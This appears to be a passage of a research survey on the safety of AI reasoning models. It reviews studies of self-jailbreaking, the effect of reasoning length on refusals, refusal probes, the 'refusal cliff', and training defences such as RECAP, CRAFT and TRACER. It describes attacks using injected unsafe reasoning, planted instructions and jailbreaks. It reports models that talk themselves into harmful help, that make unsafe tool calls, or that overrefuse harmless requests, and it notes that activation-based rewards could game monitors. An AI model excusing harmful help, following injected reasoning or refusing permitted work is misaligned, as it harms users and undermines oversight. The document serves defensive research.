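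The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked directly, those tested classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, and in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases the chain of thought included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. In the formula p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), the training had raised the probability of permissive reasoning, p(r | x), and the answers followed that reasoning.

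To test whether the sentences had a causal effect, Yong and Bach regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence in 102 cases until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences moved the model's activations towards compliance (by 3.1 on the study's scale) and away from recognising harm (by 2.9), while the replacements had almost no effect. Pushing the activations back towards recognising harm restored many refusals. This analysis was mainly on s1.1-7B, which was trained through supervised fine-tuning, so it is weaker evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning.

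Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt to justify helping, but the model no longer acted on it. A small amount of suitable data therefore taught this model to reject some of its own bad reasoning, though text from an outsider may be harder to reject.

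Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always have this effect. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests, and found that safety stayed the same or improved. They also offer a theoretical reason. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy keeps the original model's ways of responding and reweights them by success:

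p_new(r | x) = p_old(r | x) · exp(g(r) / β) / Z

Here r is a way of responding, g(r) is its chance of success on the task, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reweighting leaves average safety unchanged if task success is statistically independent of safety, but can raise or lower it if the two are related.

The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. A habit of looking for ways to complete a task helps in mathematics, and it could also help a model find an excuse to answer a harmful request. UniReason and Nemotron, the two models that Yong and Bach list as trained only with reinforcement learning, both showed self-jailbreaking, so the assumption evidently fails in some cases. The two papers used different models, training data and tests, and neither isolates the reason for their disagreement. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on grade-school mathematics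 and stopped early, which may have limited the damage.

### Reinforcement learning also teaches self-correction

There is a good case against blaming reinforcement learning itself. Models trained with it recheck their steps and correct themselves, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did without any worked examples to copy. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, gave models a usable ability to correct themselves. In safety training, *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced higher safety scores than supervised fine-tuning in nearly all categories of harmful request.

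The content of the training seems to matter more than the method. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the 7B model reasoned safely 45% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on examples of careful safety reasoning (the STAR-1 dataset), compared with 27% after GRPO with a single reward. SAVeR², which also uses GRPO but with different rewards and data, reached 78%. Peng and colleagues also kept reinforcement learning but changed what the model practised on by adding flawed openings to the training.

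The group advantage may explain why reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its mistakes in mathematics but leave it prone to continuing from an unsafe opening. On a hard math problem, seven attempts may fail while the eighth corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update reinforces everything in it, including the correction. On a harmful request that the model nearly always refuses, an attempt that starts badly and recovers gets an advantage of zero. No published experiment appears to have tested this difference directly.

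## Does longer reasoning make refusals stronger or weaker?

If reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct itself, a longer chain of thought should give it more chances to do so. OpenAI published hopeful evidence for this in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. Neither model had extra training against the attacks, so any improvement had to come from the reasoning.

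Reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear rule. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted commands. For an attack of fixed strength, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. (Some attacks also failed when the models reasoned very little, apparently because they couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.)

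More reasoning helped the model refuse harmful requests that used a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. But another language model that kept rewriting each request succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the test. Many of the rewritten requests also had legitimate uses, so the grader may have marked attacks as successful when OpenAI's policy allowed the answer. If so, the measured success rate is too high, but the test still gives no evidence that reasoning helped.

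Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They succeeded at every level, but needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest and 22.6 at the highest, so the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. At the three levels in between, they averaged 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, too few to tell those three levels apart.

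Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack: the ability to tell the parts of its input apart, clear safety rules, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules. Imitated reasoning exploits a model's difficulty in telling the parts of its input apart, so these results give little reason to expect longer reasoning to stop it.

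### Average effects and individual cases

In the same experiments, attacks succeeded more often when the chain of thought was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. This was true at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest.

This doesn't contradict the main result, because the two comparisons are different. Let e be the amount of reasoning that the experimenter requests and L the length of the chain that the model then writes. The main result is that

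P(attack succeeds | e)

tends to fall as e rises. The result about long chains holds e fixed and finds that

P(attack succeeds | e, L)

is higher when L is unusually large. The experimenter chooses e, so differences between levels show its effect. But L depends partly on the prompt. A confusing attack could lengthen the chain and also make the model more likely to fail, even if the extra length did no harm. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it.

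An average improvement can also hide cases that get worse. Suppose that 30 out of 100 attacks succeed against a model that reasons briefly. With more reasoning, 20 of those 30 fail, but five attacks that used to fail now succeed. The success rate falls from 30% to 15%, but an attacker who can try all 100 will find the five that work only with more reasoning.

### Setting the length directly

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, controlled the reasoning length L directly. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made the model answer once its chain reached the set length, and made it keep reasoning if it finished early.

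The models' final answers became safer or stayed equally safe as reasoning got longer. With longer chains, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in about 80% of attempts, up from about 60%. Length made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

In the tests with planted instructions and secrets, the prompt explicitly told the model what not to do. Wu and colleagues think longer chains gave the model more chances to recognise that rule and follow it. A harmful request comes with no such instruction, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable help may be unclear. This explanation matches OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps most when the rule is clear.

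The picture reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought instead of the answer. For a distilled 14B model, the share of chains free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' safety by this measure fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and explain it with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability q of being unsafe, whatever came before it, then

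P(at least one unsafe token in L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − q)^L

With q at one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

Part of this "law" follows from how failures are counted. Adding text to a chain can never remove an unsafe token already in it. A chain that repeated a secret while deciding not to reveal it would also count as a failure. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. An unsafe chain followed by a safe answer is no use to someone trying to change the final answer, but it can give away a secret if the chain is visible.

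A chain of thought can also cause harm when nobody reads it, because some models call tools while they reason, and a safe final answer wouldn't undo an unsafe call. Wu and colleagues simulated tool calls during reasoning in open-weight models. When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one Phi model went from making no unsafe calls to making them in about 13% of cases. The simulation is only indirect evidence about models trained to use real tools.

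The effect of longer reasoning on refusals also depends on what the model reasons about. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusal of a harmful request. A test that changes only the length of the reasoning can miss this effect.

### Where the model decides to refuse

More reasoning can change a refusal only if the model hasn't already settled on its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied when four open-weight models settle on theirs. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had each model write five separate chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

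If s is the score, x the prompt and r the chain of thought, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

Var(s | x) = average over r of Var(s | x, r) + variance over r of the mean score given x and r

The first part is the variation that remains once the chain is fixed, and the second comes from differences between chains. Suppose a prompt produces two chains equally often, one that always leads to refusal and one that always leads to full compliance. The total variance is then 0.25, all of it from the choice of chain.

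Yamaguchi and colleagues compared standard deviations, the square roots of such variances. Fixing the chain greatly reduced the spread of scores for many prompts in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome. However, that model refused most requests, so its scores varied less even before the chain was fixed.

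For each of two models, they then took 32 prompts for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut the chains after each sentence and let the model finish ten times from each cut. In a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and often the first sentence was enough. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

Gpt-oss-20b had gone through deliberative alignment, while the distilled model had no documented safety training of its own. One would expect the contrast if deliberative alignment teaches a model to work through a decision. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

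Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found much earlier signs of the decision. They trained probes on the activations at the first token of the chain to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b. The first word was a poor predictor, so nearly all the information was in the activations.

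They also cut each chain at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among those answers. This is 1 for an even split, 0.19 for a 95% to 5% split, and 0 when all the answers agree. After a fifth of the chain, it averaged less than 0.2.

Later text in the chains often looked like deliberation but had little effect on the final answer. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The rest usually moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation seems to happen, but rarely.

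The two studies are more compatible than they seem. A probe can score well if a model reliably refuses some requests and reliably answers others, because the prompt largely determines whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, where the chain of thought has the most influence. Longer reasoning probably matters most for those requests too.

A decision that is predictable at the first token can still depend on the text that follows, since the prediction describes only what happens when nobody interferes. Peng's unsafe openings, for example, led Qwen3-4B to comply with some requests it would otherwise have refused. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also found that in one distilled model the chain of thought helps sustain a refusal.

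### The refusal cliff

In some models with weak safety training, the failure seems to come at the very end of the chain. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, traced it with a linear probe of refusal. The method resembles the role probes, but there are only two outcomes, refusal and an ordinary answer. If h stands for the activations at one token, the probe computes

refusal score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

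where w is a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. The score runs from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. It classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly. They then used it to score every token as models reasoned about harmful requests.

In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and stayed about as high as in better-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, and the models often complied. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests showed little or no fall, and in some the score rose at the end.

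When Yin and colleagues cut the poorly aligned models' reasoning short and made them answer, the cliff became smaller and the refusal rate went up. This differs from Wu and colleagues' finding that reasoning length hardly affected refusals of harmful requests, perhaps because they tested a wider range of models.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but the probe doesn't fully support that reading. All the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and all the ordinary answers from harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. Ri and colleagues gave their probes a harder task, which also included separating refusals from compliance among harmful requests alone. They found the two outcomes easy to distinguish at the start and end of the chain but much harder in the middle. A high refusal score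 in the middle may therefore reveal little about what the model will do.

Yin and colleagues found stronger evidence in a causal test. When they disabled a small set of internal components that lowered the refusal score at the cliff, the score rose and the attack success rate fell below 10% in the poorly aligned models. This shows that those components contribute to compliance and that the models could often refuse without further training, but it doesn't prove that the models had already decided to refuse. They also warn that disabling parts of a model can damage its other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

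They therefore developed a repair that uses ordinary training. For each example in a set of about 40,000, they measured how far the refusal score fell from its highest point during the reasoning to its value just before the answer. They then fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, about 1.7% of the set. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks.

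| Safety training | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 examples chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 examples with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the small set achieved most of the improvement, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as after training on the full set. It also reduced general ability less. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the two models lost 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after training on all the data.

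It is less clear that these examples were useful because of the size of the drop. The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, and Yong and Bach restored refusals in another model with only 50 examples of careful reasoning. The training data also came from WildJailbreak, so results on that dataset are a weaker test of whether the repair works against unfamiliar attacks.

### When more reasoning helps

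Several tests from 2026 compare models with reasoning switched on and off. Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran this comparison on four sizes of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026). Each model had the same weights in both settings, so training couldn't explain the difference. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated unsafe.

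| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rise was statistically significant for the three smaller models but not for the 8B model. When Latif and colleagues counted either an unsafe chain or an unsafe answer as a failure, failure rates rose by 5 to 13 points at all four sizes. Some of that larger rise comes from the measure, because a model with reasoning switched on produces two texts that can be unsafe.

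Another comparison used two versions of OLMo 3 with the same base model, one trained to reason at length and one trained to answer directly. The reasoning version gave more unsafe answers on both benchmarks, 7.6% against 3.9% on one and 15.3% against 9.8% on the other. The two versions also had different training data, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

A model that gives more unsafe answers when it reasons may have become more willing to help with any request. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of a set of harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on, and another 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. No model improved on both kinds. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both, while gpt-oss-20b tended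 to refuse more of both. Reasoning therefore reduced either harmful compliance or overrefusal while increasing the other, and didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect also depends on the attack. Reasoning slightly raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers to Latif's requests, but *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found that it lowered the success rates of two jailbreaks on the same model by about 17 to 18 percentage points. This may be because a jailbreak can contain a deception that the model discovers by reasoning, while a plainly harmful request hides little.

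The most favourable recent evidence fits that explanation. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose models had to infer. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe responses from 72% to 92% for short inputs and from 12% to 63% for long ones. Even at high effort, many responses to long inputs were unsafe.

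Longer reasoning seems to help when it lets a model find a request's hidden purpose or apply a clear rule, provided that the model has learned to act on what it finds. Deliberative alignment aims to teach this, which may be why the gpt-oss models often benefit. Longer reasoning helps much less when the request is plainly harmful and the model already tends to comply. It can also do harm if the chain of thought is visible or can trigger actions before the model answers.

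These tests did not measure how the amount of reasoning affects refusals in the strongest commercial models. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of only 2.5% to 5.5% for three of them, but compared the models with one another rather than at different amounts of reasoning. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only on OpenAI's open-weight models.

None of the experiments on length started from injected reasoning either. A longer chain would give a model more chances to return to the user's request and reconsider. But a model that accepts an unsafe opening could use the extra tokens to build on it, and raising the token limit alone wouldn't train it not to.

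## Can a model be trained to reject bad reasoning?

The most direct way to teach a model to reject bad reasoning is to give it some during training. Peng and colleagues do this with RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling). Some of their training prompts come with the opening of a chain of thought already written, which always leans the wrong way, towards helping with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there and earns a good reward only if its final answer is right for the request.

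In one harmless example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program. The model has to continue from a supplied opening to its reasoning, which states that the request is unsafe and should be refused. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning followed this reasoning and refused, while one trained with RECAP explained how to stop the program.

### How flawed openings restore the training signal

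The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests came with flawed openings of 500 words, and the mathematics problems had none. The unsafe openings came from a distilled DeepSeek model with weak safety training. To get overcautious ones, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on only safety examples, which made it refuse too readily, then collected its reasoning about harmless requests.

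Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely reaches such openings, so RECAP supplies the opening s directly. Training then tries to raise

average reward = Σ_c p(c | x, s) · Σ_a p(a | x, s, c) · R(x, a)

where c is the model's continuation and a its answer. The probability of writing s no longer appears, so its rarity doesn't matter.

The comparison between rollouts also changes, because all 16 rollouts in a group start from the same opening and differ only in how the model continues. Suppose the model recovers in four of them, which get a reward of 1, and follows the opening in the other 12, which get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each recovery gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In a group where every attempt succeeds, each advantage is zero.

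If A_i is the advantage of rollout i and ℓ is the length of the opening in tokens, each update moves the weights roughly in the direction

Σ_i A_i · Σ_{t > ℓ} ∇ log p(y_{i,t} | x, s, earlier tokens)

(The full version also limits the size of each step.) The inner sum starts after the opening, so the update treats the opening as fixed context and doesn't reward or penalise the model for text it didn't write.

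The test scores of an 8-billion-parameter model give a rough idea of how much signal this adds. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered safely 97% of the time on plain harmful requests but only 79% of the time after a flawed opening. If those rates applied equally to every request and the reward were pass or fail, about 60% of groups of 16 answers to a plain request would be entirely safe, and the model would learn nothing from them. With flawed openings, the share would be about 2%.

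### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models with RECAP and two more copies with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. The table gives scores averaged over three runs. The first four rows are safety scores, the next two give the share of harmless requests the model helped with, and the last gives accuracy in mathematics. Fortress is a benchmark of adversarial requests written by experts, with a matching harmless set.

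| Test | 8B, before | 8B, ordinary | 8B, RECAP | 14B, before | 14B, ordinary | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT, flawed openings | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress, adversarial | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
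| Fortress, harmless | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as average gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% in helpfulness on overrefusal tests. These percentages are relative to the ordinary model's scores, and the gains in percentage points are about 10, 15 and 6.

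The 12.3% comes almost entirely from the test with flawed openings, which makes up half of the "direct harmful" category. On plain harmful requests, RECAP added three points for the 8B model and nothing for the 14B model, because ordinary training had already brought both models' scores close to 100.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also helped after flawed openings, although its training had never included them. It raised the two models' scores by 34 and 31 points, so practice on a model's own mistakes does carry over to these openings. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts helped much less, with scores of 57.5 and 59.1. About one answer in five was still unsafe after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with fewer than one in 50 after RECAP.

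A further test used Qwen3-4B, which was already much safer than the distilled models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score after flawed openings only from 76.7 to 80.2, while RECAP raised it to 99.7. This fits the explanation that a model learns little from requests it already refuses. The result was the same whether the training openings came from a DeepSeek-distilled model or a small Llama model.

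RECAP almost eliminates the failures on this test, even though it rewards only the final answer, as ordinary training does. An answer-only reward can therefore teach a model to recover if training includes situations that call for recovery. This suggests that the weakness comes mainly from a lack of practice at recovering rather than from the form of the reward, at least for openings of this kind.

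The gain in helpfulness is less certain. Much of it comes from the 8B model, which ordinary training had made more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP brought it back to slightly above its starting point. When Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pass-or-fail safety reward, ordinary training hardly reduced the XSTest score (89.2), and RECAP's advantage shrank from 14 points to 6. RECAP still led by 12 points after flawed openings.

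Human ratings suggest that automated judges did not exaggerate the improvement in safety. In a sample of 250 answers, three annotators rated 92.8% of RECAP's answers as safe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training. GPT-4o, the judge in most of the safety tests, rated 93.6% and 82.4% as safe. GPT-4o played no part in the training reward, which used other models to score safety and overrefusal.

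### How many flawed openings, and how long?

In a separate set of runs, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests that came with an unsafe opening. They used the 8B model, left out the mathematics problems and gave the harmless requests no openings.

| Share with an unsafe opening | StrongREJECT, flawed openings | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
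| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

Giving the model a flawed opening on a quarter of harmful training requests produced most of the improvement in how it handled such openings. Larger shares mainly improved its resistance to jailbreaks, with gains up to 75%, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. At 100%, the WildJailbreak score fell again, perhaps because the model no longer practised starting its own reasoning safely on harmful requests. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

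The length of the openings involved a similar trade-off. As they grew from 100 to 500 words, the score after flawed openings rose from 93.0 to 98.4, while the XSTest score fell by only about a point. At 700 words, the XSTest score dropped to 86.8 and the model became slightly less safe after flawed openings.

Because these runs had no overcautious openings, they can't show how much that half of the method contributes. The main experiment added both kinds of openings at once, so the claim that overcautious openings reduce overrefusal is plausible but hasn't been tested separately.

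In the most informative comparison, the model was trained with safe openings instead of unsafe ones. It then scored 57.8 after flawed openings, well below the 82.4 it reached when trained with no openings. When the supplied reasoning is already sound, the model can earn its reward by following it, so it practises following reasoning rather than checking it. Training a model to continue sound reasoning may therefore make it more vulnerable to flawed reasoning.

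### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Peng and colleagues then tested two attacks meant to prevent recovery. In the first, the attacker controls the entire chain of thought and the model can only write the answer. RECAP scored 98.1 for safety on the 8B model and 96.5 on the 14B model, compared with 70.3 and 73.5 after ordinary training. In the second, the attacker interferes again after the model has recovered. After three rounds, RECAP still scored 97.4, while the ordinarily trained model had fallen to 69.7.

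The first of these results is surprising because a model that writes no reasoning can't recover in its reasoning, so RECAP must also have changed how the model answers once a flawed chain is complete. That is useful under attack, but it might also mean that the model's answers depend less on its chain of thought in general, as Ye suspected of closed models trained heavily against such attacks. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how much a RECAP-trained model's answers depend on its own reasoning.

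Some evidence suggests that the model does reconsider as it reasons. On WildJailbreak, where the model writes the whole chain itself, it questioned its reasoning in 74% of chains after RECAP training, compared with 44% after ordinary training. When given flawed openings, it sometimes questioned the reasoning as it continued, and in 69% of the chains where it did so, it first did so after the first quarter of its continuation. A model that had only learned to detect the end of the supplied text would probably react sooner.

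RECAP also helped against five jailbreaks not used in its training, all of which act through the user's message. The 8B model's safety scores ranged from 79 to 88 with RECAP, compared with 52 to 71 with ordinary training. Between 12% and 21% of the attacks therefore still succeeded against the RECAP-trained model.

The attacks on the chain reused unsafe reasoning from a small distilled model, much like the reasoning used in training. None of these tests had an attacker search for new flawed reasoning that works against a RECAP-trained model. A score of 98 on the reused reasoning is strong evidence that the model resists flaws similar to those in its training, but much weaker evidence that it would resist reasoning written to defeat the defence.

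### Harmful text partway through

RECAP places its flaws at the start of the chain. Lyu and colleagues, who also developed the theory of why refusals are shallow, trained models to return to a refusal from harmful text anywhere in an answer. For each harmful request, they build several partial answers in which a refusal gives way to harmful text. They then pick the one from which the model is currently most inclined to continue harmfully, and reduce

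loss = −log p(refusal | x, worst partial answer)

Training a model to reject bad reasoning borrows from adversarial training, where a model is trained on the most difficult inputs a search can find. Different inputs become the most difficult as the model learns. Half of each training batch is ordinary instructions, to preserve the model's usual behaviour.

Lyu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary refusal training and with an earlier method by Qi and colleagues, which trains a model to recover only from harmful openings. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ranges covering harmful passages of four lengths.

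| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings gave some protection later in the answer, but much less than training it to recover at those later points. On Gemma-2-9B, the model trained to recover from any point did worse against harmful openings (14% to 29%) than the one trained only on openings (7% to 23%). RECAP might have a similar gap, since its training never introduces a flaw after the model has begun sound reasoning of its own.

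The method also lowered the success rates of four common jailbreaks, in one case from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, that comparison is with the original model, so further refusal training of any kind might have produced part of the gain.

This evidence applies to reasoning models only by analogy. Lyu and colleagues tested three chat models, trained them with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and placed the harmful text in the answer rather than in a chain of thought. They counted an attack as successful if no stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, which is a crude test for models they had just trained on stock refusals. They didn't test overrefusal, and they present the method as a first step.

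### Rewarding agreement between internal state and text

Another approach changes the reward. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CRAFT, which uses the model's activations as well as its text. CRAFT is meant to correct models that give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

CRAFT first trains a small network to sort chains of thought as safe, unsafe or in need of reconsideration, based on the activations at the last token of the reasoning. From the same activations, it estimates a probability p_z that the reasoning is safe. A separate judge reads the text and gives a probability p_y that the response is safe. During reinforcement learning, the model earns

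agreement reward = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

If the judge rates an answer 0.95 but the score from the activations is 0.30, the reward is only 0.35. If the activation score is 0.90, the reward is 0.95. Two low scores that match also earn a high reward, so this reward alone wouldn't make a model safe. CRAFT adds one reward for safe text and another for activations close to those of safe reasoning.

Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT on Qwen3-4B and a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scored the harmfulness of the models' reasoning and answers on two benchmarks, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and averaged the scores. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.10 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.06 for Llama, while average scores in mathematics and programming rose slightly. In tests on Qwen, removing the agreement reward raised the average harm score to 0.37, more than removing either of the other two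 rewards.

The StrongREJECT grader supplied the text reward and also scored the final answers, so the models were trained to do well on one of the tests used to evaluate them. Luo and colleagues repeated the evaluation on one benchmark with a Llama safety classifier and found similar improvements. That classifier wasn't fully independent either, because it had helped validate the safe-reasoning labels used to train CRAFT.

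They also offer a proof that a model can't settle on safe answers with unsafe internal states, because it could always earn more reward by making the two agree. The proof assumes that training can shift the final activations slightly without changing anything the model writes. But then training could also game the reward by changing what the activations appear to show while leaving the written reasoning as it was. The written reasoning also improved, which suggests that this wasn't the main effect here. Still, developers who also use activations to monitor a model have reason to be careful about training on them.

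CRAFT's results are only indirect evidence about attacks in which the attacker supplies the reasoning. Some test requests contained jailbreaks, but the models always wrote their own chains of thought. Agreement might make a model more consistent without making it more critical of outside text.

### Rejecting bad evidence without ignoring good evidence

A model that learns to distrust supplied reasoning may also reject valid corrections. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) tried to train models to resist false reasoning and still accept valid corrections. Their models first solve a school mathematics problem, then receive true or false text from an outside source, and then answer again. The false text might offer another line of reasoning, state a wrong answer as verified, or tell the model to abandon its solution.

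The reward for the second answer has five parts:

reward = 0.25 · correct answer + 0.25 · valid steps + 0.20 · sound earlier steps kept + 0.20 · response to evidence + 0.10 · length

The fourth part rewards a model for keeping a right answer despite false evidence, or for correcting a wrong answer because of true evidence. It penalizes the model for changing a right answer because of false evidence, and gives a small penalty for ignoring a true correction.

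A separate term in the training objective encourages the model to keep its second solution close to the important steps of the first. The term applies only if the first answer was right and the new evidence is false. Without these conditions, training would also teach the model to stick to its mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model that had solved a problem got it wrong after reading false text in a retrieved document. The table shows how the rate for Qwen2.5-3B fell as they added each part of the method.

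| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Practice with attacks, reward for the correct answer only | 21.3% |
| Practice with attacks, five-part reward | 13.8% |
| Full method | 6.1% |

Practice with a simple reward produced about three quarters of the improvement, which fits the RECAP results. The more elaborate objective cut the remaining failures by more than two thirds.

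The protection was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time when the researchers reworded the false text and 23.8% of the time when they designed it to counter the training. The untrained model failed 70.0% of the time in the second test. The model trained on retrieved documents also failed about 26% of the time when the same text came from a tool or another agent. Training on both documents and tool output lowered the average failure rate across four sources to 13.9%. A 7B model trained only on documents did better still, at 9.4% after a single pass through the data.

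Mishra and colleagues put useful evidence and a malicious instruction in the same text to check that the model hadn't just learned to ignore documents. The trained model answered 81% to 83% of these problems correctly when the instruction was absent. Adding the instruction changed 14% to 18% of its correct answers, compared with 46% to 58% for the untrained model. These results are good evidence that the trained model doesn't reject all documents, but the test doesn't measure whether it will give up a wrong answer when corrected. Mishra and colleagues warn that aggressive defences can make a model distrust valid evidence.

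The researchers' reward also depends on knowing which evidence is true. They knew this because they wrote the evidence, and the model could check a claim by redoing the arithmetic. Outside mathematics, a model often can't verify a claim, such as a statement that a user is authorised to see a file. Training could still teach caution there, but rewarding the right amount would be harder.

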